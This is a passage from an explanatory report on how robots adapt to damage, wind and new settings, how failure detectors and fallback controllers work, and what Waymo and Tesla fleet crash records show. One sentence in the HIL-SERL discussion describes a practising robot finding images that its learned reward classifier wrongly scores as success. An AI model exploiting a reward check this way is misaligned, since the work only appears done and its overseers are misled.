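Outdoors, the robot walked through sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It managed a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, though its training had included no stairs. Like ANYmal, it handled real ground after training only on simulated ground. These trials don't show how much of the success came from adaptation, because nobody tested the non-adapting version outdoors.

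### Damaged legs and new bodies

Half a second of memory may be too short to detect that a leg has stopped bending. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) extended the memory to many seconds and trained the policy on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. In training, each simulated robot could make several attempts in a row. The memory carried over between attempts and the reward counted all of them, so the policy could earn more reward by learning from an early fall.

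In simulated tests, the policy controlled models of ten existing robots it had not trained on. On average it covered 96% of the distance to its goal, or 98% if it had five seconds to practise first. Policies trained specifically for each robot covered 99%. A policy that received the robot's dimensions but had a short memory covered 78%, so a long memory seems to have been more useful than a description of the body. Liu and colleagues also ran their policy on physical robots. It walked on three legs when a knee was stuck, and it began to take steps when a wheeled robot's wheels locked.

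By 2026, several groups had tested physical robots with faults like these. In one of the clearer comparisons, *HORIZON* (2026) tested a four-legged robot with locked knees, 15 cm stilts or attached iron balls weighing 3 or 5 kg. A trial succeeded only if the robot kept its balance and kept walking without support. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomization could not walk forward on stilts, and it fell over when the front knees were locked. The paper's new method trained more on conditions from which the robot could still recover. Neither policy was trained on the physical robot.

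*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) is closer to Kumar and colleagues' method, but its network estimates physical quantities, such as the range of each joint, so that engineers can check them. While the robot was walking, the experimenters cut the range of the joints in its right front leg to 30% of normal. The robot began to use that leg as a crutch and swung the left one forward. With the range cut to 10%, or with a 5 kg load, a policy without adaptation failed early. The adapting robot walked for longer and went further, but did not fully recover.

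*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a robot that walked on its front legs alone after experimenters switched off both hind legs. It also crossed rocky ground on three legs. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations. Heavier robots are harder to keep upright after a fault, and *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) tested a 68 kg robot with a joint that had lost all power. The physical trials took place on flat ground, and uneven ground was tested only in simulation.

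*FT-WBC* (2026) tested a four-legged robot with an arm that had to pick up an object from the ground and place it at various heights, with 20 trials for each height and type of fault. With a jammed joint, which the training had not modelled, the robot survived 14 of 20 trials (70%) at the greatest height, 90 cm. The 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for that rate is 46% to 88%. Survival is also a lower standard than placing the object correctly.

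### Finding a new gait by trial and error

A robot can also experiment when something has gone wrong, without knowing what the fault is. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) showed this with a six-legged robot that lost the use of one or two legs.

Before the damage, a program tried millions of gaits in a simulator and kept the fastest one it found for each pattern of leg use. A pattern was defined by the share of time each of the six legs spent on the ground, in steps of a quarter. The program found gaits for about 13,000 of the 5⁶, or 15,625, possible patterns. The resulting map listed each gait with its predicted speed on an intact robot.

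When the real robot slowed down, it tried a promising gait from the map for a few seconds and measured its speed with an onboard camera. If the map predicted 0.30 metres per second and the robot reached only 0.05, for example, the program would lower its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for gaits that used the legs in a similar pattern. One failure could therefore rule out many gaits that relied on the missing leg. The robot stopped searching when a gait reached at least 90% of the highest speed the map still predicted for any gait.

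Cully and colleagues repeated the search 40 times for each condition. Speeds in the table are in metres per second, and those for the gaits the robot found are medians.

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait | Gait found by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
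| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The standard gait is a weak baseline here, since nobody designed it for a damaged robot. After adapting, the damaged robot was still between a quarter and almost half slower than the intact robot, which reached a speed of 0.32 with the same method. But it recovered quickly, in a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. Without the map, an ordinary search through the gait's 36 settings found nothing that worked.

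All the variety in this experiment came from simulation, supplemented by about a minute of real walking. That minute was valuable because it came from the damaged robot itself, whereas recordings from intact robots, however many, would not have shown which leg was missing.

A robot working alone outdoors would have to experiment wherever it fell. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) studies this harder case, so far only in simulation. A six-legged robot loses a leg in mid-stride, the severed part stays on the ground as an obstacle, and nobody sets the robot upright.

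### Adjusting to the wind

A drone hit by a gust has less than a minute to adapt. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) divides the problem into a part the drone learns in advance and a much smaller part it learns in the air.

The model approximates the force of the wind on the drone as φ(x)c. The functions φ describe how the force depends on the drone's own motion x, and are the same in every wind. The coefficients c depend on the wind. A neural network learned φ from 12 minutes of real flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second.

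A drone tilts into the wind, so the network could have identified each training wind from the tilt and memorized it. To prevent this shortcut, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to predict the wind from the first network's output, and rewarded the first network for making that prediction difficult.

In flight, the drone updates c 50 times a second. For a single coefficient, the rule is

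dc/dt = −λc − (P/R)φ(φc − y) + Pφs

The first term slowly pulls c back towards zero, its value in still air. The second adjusts c to reduce the difference between the predicted force φc and the measured force y. The third responds to s, which combines the drone's errors in position and speed, so c also changes when the drone drifts off its path. P is large when the estimate of c is uncertain, and R is large when the force measurements are noisy.

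Suppose φ = 1, P/R is 2 per second, λ is negligible and the drone is on course. If the drone predicts a force of 2 newtons but measures 5, c starts rising at 6 newtons per second. After one second, the gap between the predicted and measured forces has shrunk from 3 newtons to about 0.4. Doubling R would halve the correction speed, which is sensible if the sensor is unreliable.

O'Connell and colleagues flew a drone in a figure of eight in a wind tunnel and measured its average distance from the intended path. The two strongest winds in the table were stronger than any in the training flights.

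| Controller | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow correction only | 9.9 cm | 14.7 cm | 21.6 cm |
| Fast adaptation, without training flights | 5.7 cm | 6.9 cm | 11.2 cm |
| Fast adaptation, with training flights by another drone | 4.4 cm | 5.9 cm | 9.4 cm |
| Fast adaptation, with its own training flights | 3.7 cm | 5.3 cm | 8.7 cm |

In the strongest wind, fast adaptation reduced the error by 10.4 cm, and training on the drone's own flights reduced it by another 2.5 cm. Training on flights by a different drone, about half the weight, helped nearly as much. The training data came from real flights, but under controlled conditions in a wind tunnel. Each result is based on only six laps, but the four controllers ranked in the same order in all three winds.

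### Practice with a person at the controls

To learn a skill it lacks, a robot has to change the policy itself, not just a few coefficients. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, a method that trains a robot arm on the physical task while a person watches.

The person first steers the arm to collect about 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A network trained on these images learns to recognize success, and its output serves as the reward. The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot begins to practise. When the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo, the person briefly takes over with a hand-held controller.

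The program stores the person's corrections with the demonstrations and draws half of each training batch from this collection. The other half comes from the record of practice, which includes both the corrections and the robot's own failures. In HG-DAgger, a policy copies the expert's corrections. Here, reinforcement learning also uses the outcome of each attempt, so the policy can find a better solution than the person's.

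Too much human help can impair the robot's learning. If the person often takes over for a long stretch and finishes the task, the program overestimates how promising the situation was before the takeover. The experimenters found that short, specific corrections worked better, and they intervened less as the robot improved.

The robot learned to insert a memory card into a computer's motherboard, fit a timing belt over two pulleys and knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, all of which demand precision. After it completed a series of assembly steps on one motherboard, the computer started up. Each attempt began with the gripper in a different position. Because the policy used positions relative to the gripper, this had the same effect as moving the target, and the robot could cope when someone moved the target during an attempt.

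The training varied positions but not rooms or lamps. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), which proposes a competing method, objects that this line of work does not explicitly consider visual robustness. An arm that has practised a task for hours under one lamp may be very reliable there but fail when the lamp changes.

### Learning from its own attempts

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea, in a method called Recap, to a large vision-language-action model. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its results in making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

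A policy that simply copied its own attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes, so Recap has to separate good actions from bad ones. It trains a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain before the task is complete. Every step costs one point, and a failed attempt incurs a large penalty. The advantage of a short sequence of N actions is

A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

where V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps. Suppose the network predicts that 100 steps remain. If it predicts 80 after the next ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot has saved time. If the robot crumples the shirt and the prediction rises to 110, the advantage is −20.

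The policy then trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with an extra input that marks each action as high or low advantage. During use, the robot always receives the high-advantage mark. Engineers can also add human corrections to the training data, which they always mark as high advantage.

On espresso and the most varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and cut the failure rate roughly in half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. If the espresso failure rate halved exactly, it fell from under 20% to under 10%. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's original announcement, reports that the espresso success rate more than doubled. That would mean that the robot failed more than half the time before practice and that its failure rate fell at least fivefold. The two accounts are hard to reconcile.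 The later one, which reports the smaller improvement, has been peer reviewed.

T-shirt folding trials give the clearest evidence that a robot can learn from its own attempts. In each of two rounds, robots made 300 attempts without human corrections, and the policy then trained on the results. Successes per hour rose by 50% overall, and the success rate passed 90% after the first round. The policy did worse when Amin and colleagues left the robot's own attempts out of the final training for T-shirts and shorts and used only demonstrations and corrections. It also had less data, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of mistakes.

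Practice could also correct one fault. The researchers laid a T-shirt on the table in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar in the wrong place. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

Amin and colleagues collected the practice data in the setting where the robot would work and evaluated the policy there too, so their measured comparisons don't show whether the gains carry over to new settings. The company's demonstration of laundry folding in a new home lasted more than two hours, but without a comparable run of the earlier policy, it can't show that practice elsewhere had made the robot more robust there.

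For a café with only one espresso machine, it makes sense to test the robot on that machine. The results are good evidence that a robot's own experience makes it more reliable where it gathers that experience, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform in another café.

In *SHOES* (2026), a smaller trial, experimenters attached shoes to a legged robot, which let it cross a slotted surface that had trapped its bare feet. The shoes also slowed it when it walked backwards. After further training on the physical robot, it followed commands to walk backwards better than it had barefoot with its original, simulator-trained policy. The physical training therefore appears to have corrected some of the gap between simulation and reality, as well as the effect of the shoes. However, this was one test of one movement, and the improved policy had also received more training.

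Robots can pool their experience. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots contribute attempts to a shared policy, without new demonstrations or corrections. People still judge whether each attempt succeeded and put the objects back. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) argues for the same approach because robots in use encounter rare failures that their original training did not cover.

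### What can go wrong

A network that trains on new data can lose skills it had before, a problem known as forgetting. Recap largely avoids this by retraining the original general model in every round on all the data collected for the task. Amin and colleagues don't build on the previous round's policy because repeated training could make it drift. Each round takes an average of about 200 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor. Recap produces a separate specialist for each task, so the policy for making espresso doesn't need to retain the ability to fold a shirt.

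That is a reasonable solution for a café, but a household robot needs one policy that can keep learning without losing its other skills. It is an open question whether current models can do this. The reference list of *FAN* (2026) includes a 2026 paper on whether they can learn from real-world data without forgetting, and another that describes them as "natural continual learners" when trained by reinforcement learning.

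Faster methods run less risk of forgetting because they change less. Kumar and colleagues' robot keeps the same networks throughout and changes only its estimate of the conditions. Neural-Fly adjusts a small set of coefficients, and its rule for adjusting them includes a term that pulls them back towards their values in still air. This also means that these robots don't accumulate experience, so one that crossed an oily floor yesterday has to detect the oil again today.

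Practice can also cause damage. In theory, robots learn most from mistakes they can recover from, and the successful trials mostly used tasks that allow this. A badly folded T-shirt can be refolded in a few seconds. But in one of the failures that Amin and colleagues use to illustrate their value function, a robot tips over a water filter while trying to take it out of a refrigerator. In a home, someone would have to clean up the water. HIL-SERL limits contact force and relies on a person to step in before the robot does something irreversible, so safe practice depends on that person's constant attention.

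A faulty sensor is the most difficult case, because the robot then adapts to a change that hasn't happened. Kumar and colleagues' network infers what the ground is like by comparing the robot's commands with its measured movements. If a joint sensor begins to drift, the measured movements change even though the ground hasn't, and the network may respond as if the robot had stepped onto mud.

If Neural-Fly's force measurement always reads one newton too high, the second term of the rule pulls c towards a value one newton too high, and the drone leans against wind that isn't there. The third term corrects part of this, because the drone drifts and its position sensor detects the drift. If the position reading is also wrong, the rule cannot detect the error. O'Connell and colleagues proved that the drone's eventual distance from its path stays within a limit that grows with the error in the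 force measurement. Outdoors, where satellite positioning was less precise than the indoor cameras, the average tracking error was 7.5 cm in winds of up to 4.9 metres per second, compared with 3.7 cm in the tunnel at 4.2 metres per second. Outdoor wind is also less steady, which may explain part of the difference.

HIL-SERL has a similar weakness in its reward. The network that recognizes success is usually more than 95% accurate, but a robot that practises for long enough may find images that the network wrongly classifies as success. The experimenters therefore collected extra examples of these false successes when they noticed them.

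Measuring the result independently offers some protection against sensor errors. Cully and colleagues also tested their method on a robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. In one test, a joint was permanently offset by 45 degrees from the position the controller assumed, which has the same effect as a 45-degree error in the angle sensor. Across 14 kinds of damage, the arm usually took under 30 seconds to find a movement that worked. It could adapt because the program scored each attempt by the arm's real distance from the bin. If the program had calculated that distance from the faulty joint angle, it would have scored misses as hits.

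## Trials of failure detection and fallback

A robot that can neither handle a change nor adapt to it should at least fail safely. To do that, it has to detect that the conditions are beyond its competence and then respond safely. Most trials have tested only detection. Researchers let the robot finish its attempt, then check whether and when a detector would have raised an alarm.

### Signals of trouble

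One signal is the distance from the training data. A policy's network turns each observation into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses an action. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compare the current features f with those from training by means of the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes how they usually vary. With a single feature, this is just ((f − μ)/σ)², where σ is the standard deviation. A feature that lies 6 units from its average scores 9 if σ is 2, but only 1 if σ is 6.

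Detectors that rely on distance alone flag unfamiliar situations as failures. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested three such detectors on simulated robots that had to close a box. When the box had unfamiliar dimensions, all three raised a false alarm in every successful run. Such a detector would waste much of the benefit of a robust policy by stopping the robot in new rooms that the policy could handle.

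Another signal is disagreement among models. Several networks trained on the same data from different random starting values tend to give similar outputs on familiar observations and different outputs on unfamiliar ones, but running them all at every step takes a lot of computation. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use a related method that needs less. One network keeps its random starting values, and a second is trained to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful runs. The score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is usually larger on unfamiliar observations.

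A detector can also look for inconsistent action predictions. Many policies predict a sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then predict again, so successive predictions overlap. If one prediction has the gripper moving left and the next has it moving right, the policy may be about to fail. However, a competent policy may switch between two good ways around an obstacle. Agia and colleagues therefore sample many predictions at each step and compare the whole sets from successive steps. Römer and colleagues measure how scattered the samples are, so two tight clusters, one on each side of the obstacle, count as less uncertain than predictions spread everywhere.

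Neither method works well on a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that confidently puts a cup in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check alone caught 44% of them, and the check combined with the vision-language model caught 93%.

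Finally, engineers can train a failure predictor on successful and failed runs. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network this way to compute a failure score from the policy's features. The network needs failed runs for training, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect.

### Setting the alarm threshold

All of these scores need a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets one from the robot's own successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, let the threshold change during the run, because a score that is normal while the robot grasps a towel may be abnormal while it reaches for it. Römer and colleagues test a similar version, which works roughly as follows:

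1. Run the trained policy, keep the successful runs, and record the score s(t) at each time t.
2. Split these runs into two groups. From the first group, calculate the average score μ(t) and a typical variation w(t).
3. For each run in the second group, find its largest deviation, R = max |s(t) − μ(t)| / w(t), over all times t.
4. Sort the n values of R and let h be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable rate of false alarms.
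5. During use, raise an alarm as soon as s(t) exceeds μ(t) + h × w(t).

With α = 5% and n = 19, k is 19, so h is the largest of the 19 deviations. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its deviation is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding h and setting off a false alarm.

Because step 3 takes the maximum, the 5% false-alarm rate applies to the whole run. If each of 100 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, more than 99% of successful runs would have at least one.

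The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. With ten runs, k would be 11 but there are only ten values, so the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues each collected ten successful runs per physical task. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 19 runs, about one set in twenty would produce a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 15%.

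A more basic limitation is that the guarantee assumes the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Distribution shift, the main reason for having a detector, violates this assumption. The guarantee also covers only successful runs, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To guarantee that the detector catches a certain share of failures, engineers would need a representative sample of failures.

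### Tests on physical robots

Agia and colleagues tested their combined detector, Sentinel, on a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot had to push a chair under a table, and the chair started in positions outside the training data. Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 69% and the false alarm rate as high as 45% (95% Clopper-Pearson intervals).

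The alarms came after 9.6 seconds on average. The vision-language model took about 14 seconds to answer a query, which may be acceptable when a robot has stalled but not when it is about to hit someone. Agia and colleagues say their method detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them.

Xu and colleagues tested several failure-detection scores on a two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill, with up to 50 test runs per condition. They trained their detectors only on successful runs. The best scores averaged about 74% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. The 74% is somewhat optimistic because the best scores were chosen after the results were known.

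Most scores did worse when the thresholds came only from familiar conditions and the robot then faced a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. Some scores raised alarms in nearly every successful run. The successful runs in these conditions were often slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures.

Römer and colleagues' detector raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the predicted actions are scattered, both at once. They tested it on the chair data from the Sentinel trials and on an arm that bent a rope into a pretzel, with 20 runs each. Balanced accuracy was 96% for the chair and 85% for the rope. Some rope failures were impossible to foresee from the first image because the experimenters had twisted the rope about its own axis. The twist looked harmless until the robot put one end down and the rope sprang back.

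The alarms came after 27% of the maximum run length for the chair and 33% for the rope. For the chair, that was after about six of the 22 rounds of prediction allowed. The average chair run needed only 8 rounds, so a typical run was three quarters complete by then.

Averages over these two tasks and three simulated ones show what each choice of threshold costs:

| When the detector raises an alarm | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Share of maximum run length before the alarm |
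|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals exceed a conformal threshold that changes over time | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both exceed a simpler threshold without a guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either exceeds a constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

Römer and colleagues set the thresholds to give false-alarm rates of 1 to 10%, but even in the first row the actual rate was 16%. A likely reason is that many test runs took place in altered conditions, where the guarantee doesn't hold. They also chose the threshold type and other settings based on results from the same five tasks, so the detector might do worse on other tasks.

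A general-purpose robot may receive a task for which nobody has calibrated a detector. *SAFE* tested failure detection on new tasks with π0-FAST on a physical arm, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. The researchers trained the detector on ten tasks and held back three, repeating this with five different splits. The chance that the detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one was 87% for familiar tasks and 64% for new ones, compared with 50% for a useless detector. False alarms also exceeded the intended rate on several of the study's benchmarks when the alarm threshold was set using other tasks.

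By 2026, researchers were testing detectors on newer models. Seligmann and colleagues' detector scored distance from the training data and inconsistency in predictions, and raised an alarm if either score was too high. They trained it without using any failures, and tested it on six physical tasks with roughly 80 runs per policy. They report the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of failures caught), which is 1 for a perfect detector.

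In a task with cups, the combined detector scored 0.93 for X-VLA, a smaller model, but only 0.63 for π0.5. Part of this gap may be due to how often each policy failed, since high precision is easier to achieve when failures are common. In a task with blocks, the consistency check alone scored 0.95 for π0.5, while the combined detector scored 0.81. Combining signals protects against relying on the wrong one, but it also adds the false alarms of both.

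Warning time is hard to measure because people have to decide when a failure began. A gripper that has missed a cup twice may still succeed on the third attempt. Annotators for *SAFE* marked the moment they would have taken over. Annotators for *FailureSpot* (2026) went through each run frame by frame and marked the first clear departure from the task. The same alarm could count as early by one standard and late by the other.

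### How often an alarm is right

Failures are common in these tests, often because researchers provoked them. A robot in regular use should fail much less often, so an alarm from the same detector would be less likely to indicate a real failure.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures, raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, and monitors a robot that fails in 2% of its runs. In 1,000 runs there are 20 failures, of which the detector catches 18. There are also 980 successes, and 5% of them, or 49, set off an alarm. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are correct, or about 27%. In general,

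P(failure | alarm) = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of runs that fail, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

The table lists a detection rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 35%. At those rates, 72% of alarms would be correct in a test where half the runs fail, but only 5% would be correct if 2% of runs failed.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. At 27% precision, the robot's owner accepts 67 interruptions to prevent 18 failures. If interrupting the robot always prevents the predicted failure, this is worthwhile when a failure is more than 3.7 times as bad as an interruption. A minute's pause is worthwhile to avoid flooding a kitchen, but not to avoid folding a towel badly.

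An alarm can also be correct but too late to help, as when a cup has already left the gripper. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should evaluate detectors together with the interventions they trigger. Its method returns the robot and its policy to a saved state, tries an intervention from there, and compares the results by the cost of completing the task.

### Switching to a simpler controller

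One established way to respond to an alarm is the Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can prove safe from a known set of states. A monitor lets the complex controller act until its next action could take the robot out of that set, then switches to the simple one.

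For a wheeled robot, the simple controller might just brake. If the robot moves at speed v, brakes at a rate b and checks its surroundings every τ seconds, it needs a free distance of at least

vτ + v²/(2b)

At 1 metre per second, with a check every 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the robot travels up to 0.1 metres between checks and 0.25 metres while braking, so it needs 0.35 metres to stop. The monitor applies the brakes before the gap falls below that distance. It doesn't have to detect whether the camera image is unfamiliar or identify why the learned policy is driving towards a wall, so the safety argument doesn't depend on the learned policy.

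Whether the robot stops in time depends on its measurements and its model of the brakes, and distribution shift can affect both. If a wet floor reduces the braking rate to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 1.1 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumes 0.35 metres will switch to the fallback too late. Engineers can assume the worst floor from the start, but the robot will then stop further from everything, including objects it needs to reach, such as a table it has to clear.

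Household tasks are harder to protect this way. Engineers can verify that an arm won't exceed a force limit or enter a restricted area, but it is much harder to write, let alone verify, a simple controller that can safely put down a full pan or a half-folded sheet.

### When stopping is dangerous

Under SAE J3016, the international standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a vehicle that can't or shouldn't continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 3 system can ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, but a Level 4 system must be able to reach this state without human help.

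"Minimal" here means the lowest risk of the available options. The hard shoulder is usually safer than a traffic lane, but a car whose steering has failed may have to stop where it is. A driver approaching it at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², needs about 109 metres to stop. Moving to the roadside can also cause harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023.

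A walking robot in mid-stride is often falling towards its next foothold. If its joints lock, it may topple, and if its motors lose power, it collapses. To stop safely, it must finish the step, find a stable stance and perhaps lower itself to the ground. A drone falls if its propellers stop. It can hover only while its battery lasts and it has a usable estimate of its position, and it can land only if the space below is clear. Even a fixed arm can't always stop safely, for example if it is holding a pan over a lit stove.

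In all these cases, the fallback requires skilled control under the conditions that caused the alarm. A robot that can't walk on ice may not be able to sit down on ice either. The fallback controller therefore needs its own tests under distribution shift.

Sometimes a robot can give up one ability and carry on with the others. For example, when ANYmal's map was wrong, it kept walking by relying on information from its legs. This is safer than an emergency stop, but it works only because that information doesn't depend on the map.

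### Handing over to a remote person

A robot can also ask a person to take control remotely. Market Business News reports that owners of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, will be able to schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar or more complicated tasks. The owner decides in advance when the robot needs help, so no failure detector is needed. However, this doesn't protect against a familiar task going wrong unexpectedly.

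If an alarm triggers the handover to a remote operator, the robot has to remain safe until the operator is ready. Suppose the operator needs 15 seconds to connect, understand the scene and take control. An alarm five seconds before a spill is then useful only if the robot can hold still until the operator takes over. A robot with a remote operator therefore still needs a local fallback, particularly since the connection may fail. The operator also relies on the robot's cameras, so a dirty lens can cause errors by both the operator and the policy.

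False alarms account for much of the cost of operators. If 100 robots each did ten tasks an hour with the detector from the earlier example, they would generate 67 alarms an hour. At three minutes per alarm, this would keep more than three operators busy on average, and almost three quarters of their time would go to robots that would have succeeded anyway. Alarms also arrive in clusters, so the company would need extra operators to keep some robots from waiting.

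In a home, handing control to a remote operator also lets a stranger see the rooms. Market Business News notes that buyers need to know when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings.

### Whether experience improves fallback

The physical trials don't settle whether a detector trained on real failures recognizes failure better than one trained only on successes. *SAFE*'s detector, which learned from failures, outperformed the alternatives on the physical arm, but most of the alternatives that learned from earlier runs had also received examples of failure. One of these compared the distance to successful runs with the distance to failed ones. It scored 80% on familiar tasks and 60% on new ones, while *SAFE* scored 87% and 64%.

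A simple consistency check that used no failure data scored 45% and 38%, worse than guessing. But it also relied on a different signal, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the failure data. A fair test would be to train the same detector twice on the same number of runs, once with failures and once without.

The fall from 87% to 64% suggests that experience of failure carries over only partly to new tasks. This supports Xu and colleagues' concern that a detector trained on one set of failures may miss others. More varied training examples might help, as they do for policies. *SAFECAST* (2026) investigates this by training and calibrating detectors on deliberately altered examples.

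There is better evidence that data from the place of use help set the detector's threshold. In the towel and spill trials, Xu and colleagues reduced the constant false alarms by calibrating on successful runs from the changed conditions. The policy must succeed several times under those conditions before the detector is reliable, so this method doesn't protect the robot during its first hours in a new home.

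Experience may also reduce how often a robot needs its fallback. In one of the towel tests, a person pulled the towel out of position after the first fold. The training demonstrations included some recoveries of this kind, and the robot often finished the task. In another test, the towel started crumpled, which was rare in the training data, and an unfamiliar spatula lay beside it. The robot succeeded in 58% of 50 runs, compared with 96% under familiar conditions. The two disturbances were different, so the recoveries in the data may not explain why the robot handled the first one better.

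Trials of physical practice provide stronger support. Practice reduced how often robots needed human help in the HIL-SERL trials and how often π*0.6 failed at its hardest tasks, at least in the places where the robots had practised.

When a robot fails less often, each alarm is also less likely to be correct. If practice halves the failure rate in the earlier example from 2% to 1% and the detector stays the same, the share of correct alarms falls from 27% to 15%. To keep it at 27%, engineers would have to halve the false-alarm rate too.

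## The record of deployed fleets

Companies that deploy robots collect far more experience than any laboratory, and their robots meet changes that no test designer thought of. A fleet's record can therefore show how often its robots fail where they work, but it is much worse at showing why. Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in rented homes compared it with a second model that had the same design but less training. A taxi company has no reason to run half its cars on inferior software, so its record contains no such comparison.

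Even a simple crash rate depends on where the cars drive. Suppose a fleet crashes 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and once per million miles in cities. If city driving rises from 36% to 42% of its miles, the average rate rises by 10%, although the cars drive exactly as well as before. The crash rates are hypothetical, but the two city-driving percentages were reported by Tesla, over about a year, for Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars. They are cited in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous blogger critical of Tesla.

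### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the longest record. By June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator. It compares them with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

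| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. All the figures count crashes regardless of fault. The reduction in injury crashes was largest at intersections (15 instead of 404) and much smaller in rear-end collisions (88 instead of 169).

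Waymo calculated these rates itself, but other researchers can repeat the calculation from public data, and the method comes from peer-reviewed papers. The latest of those papers covers 56.7 million miles, so reviewers have not checked the results for most of the record. One debatable step raises the human rate to account for injury crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than that instead of 82% lower.

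The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also made an independent estimate, examining 736 crashes of self-driving cars from several companies. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that only 22% were serious enough that the police would normally have recorded them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million.

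This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cope with the ordinary variety of streets in five cities. The human comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a careful human. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and it leaves out winter driving because none of the five cities gets much snow.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. By mid-January 2026 the fleet had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles. Fortune (2026) concluded that the robotaxis crashed about eight times as often as human drivers have crashes (one every 500,000 miles) and about four times as often as they have minor collisions (one every 229,000 miles). *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) also reported the fourfold figure.

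Both ratios probably exaggerate the difference, because robotaxi companies have to report scrapes that most people would never report. If the insurance institute's 22% also held for Tesla, about 3 of the 14 crashes would count, or one every 260,000 miles. That falls between the two human figures. The calculation is rough, but it shows how much the result depends on the reporting rules.

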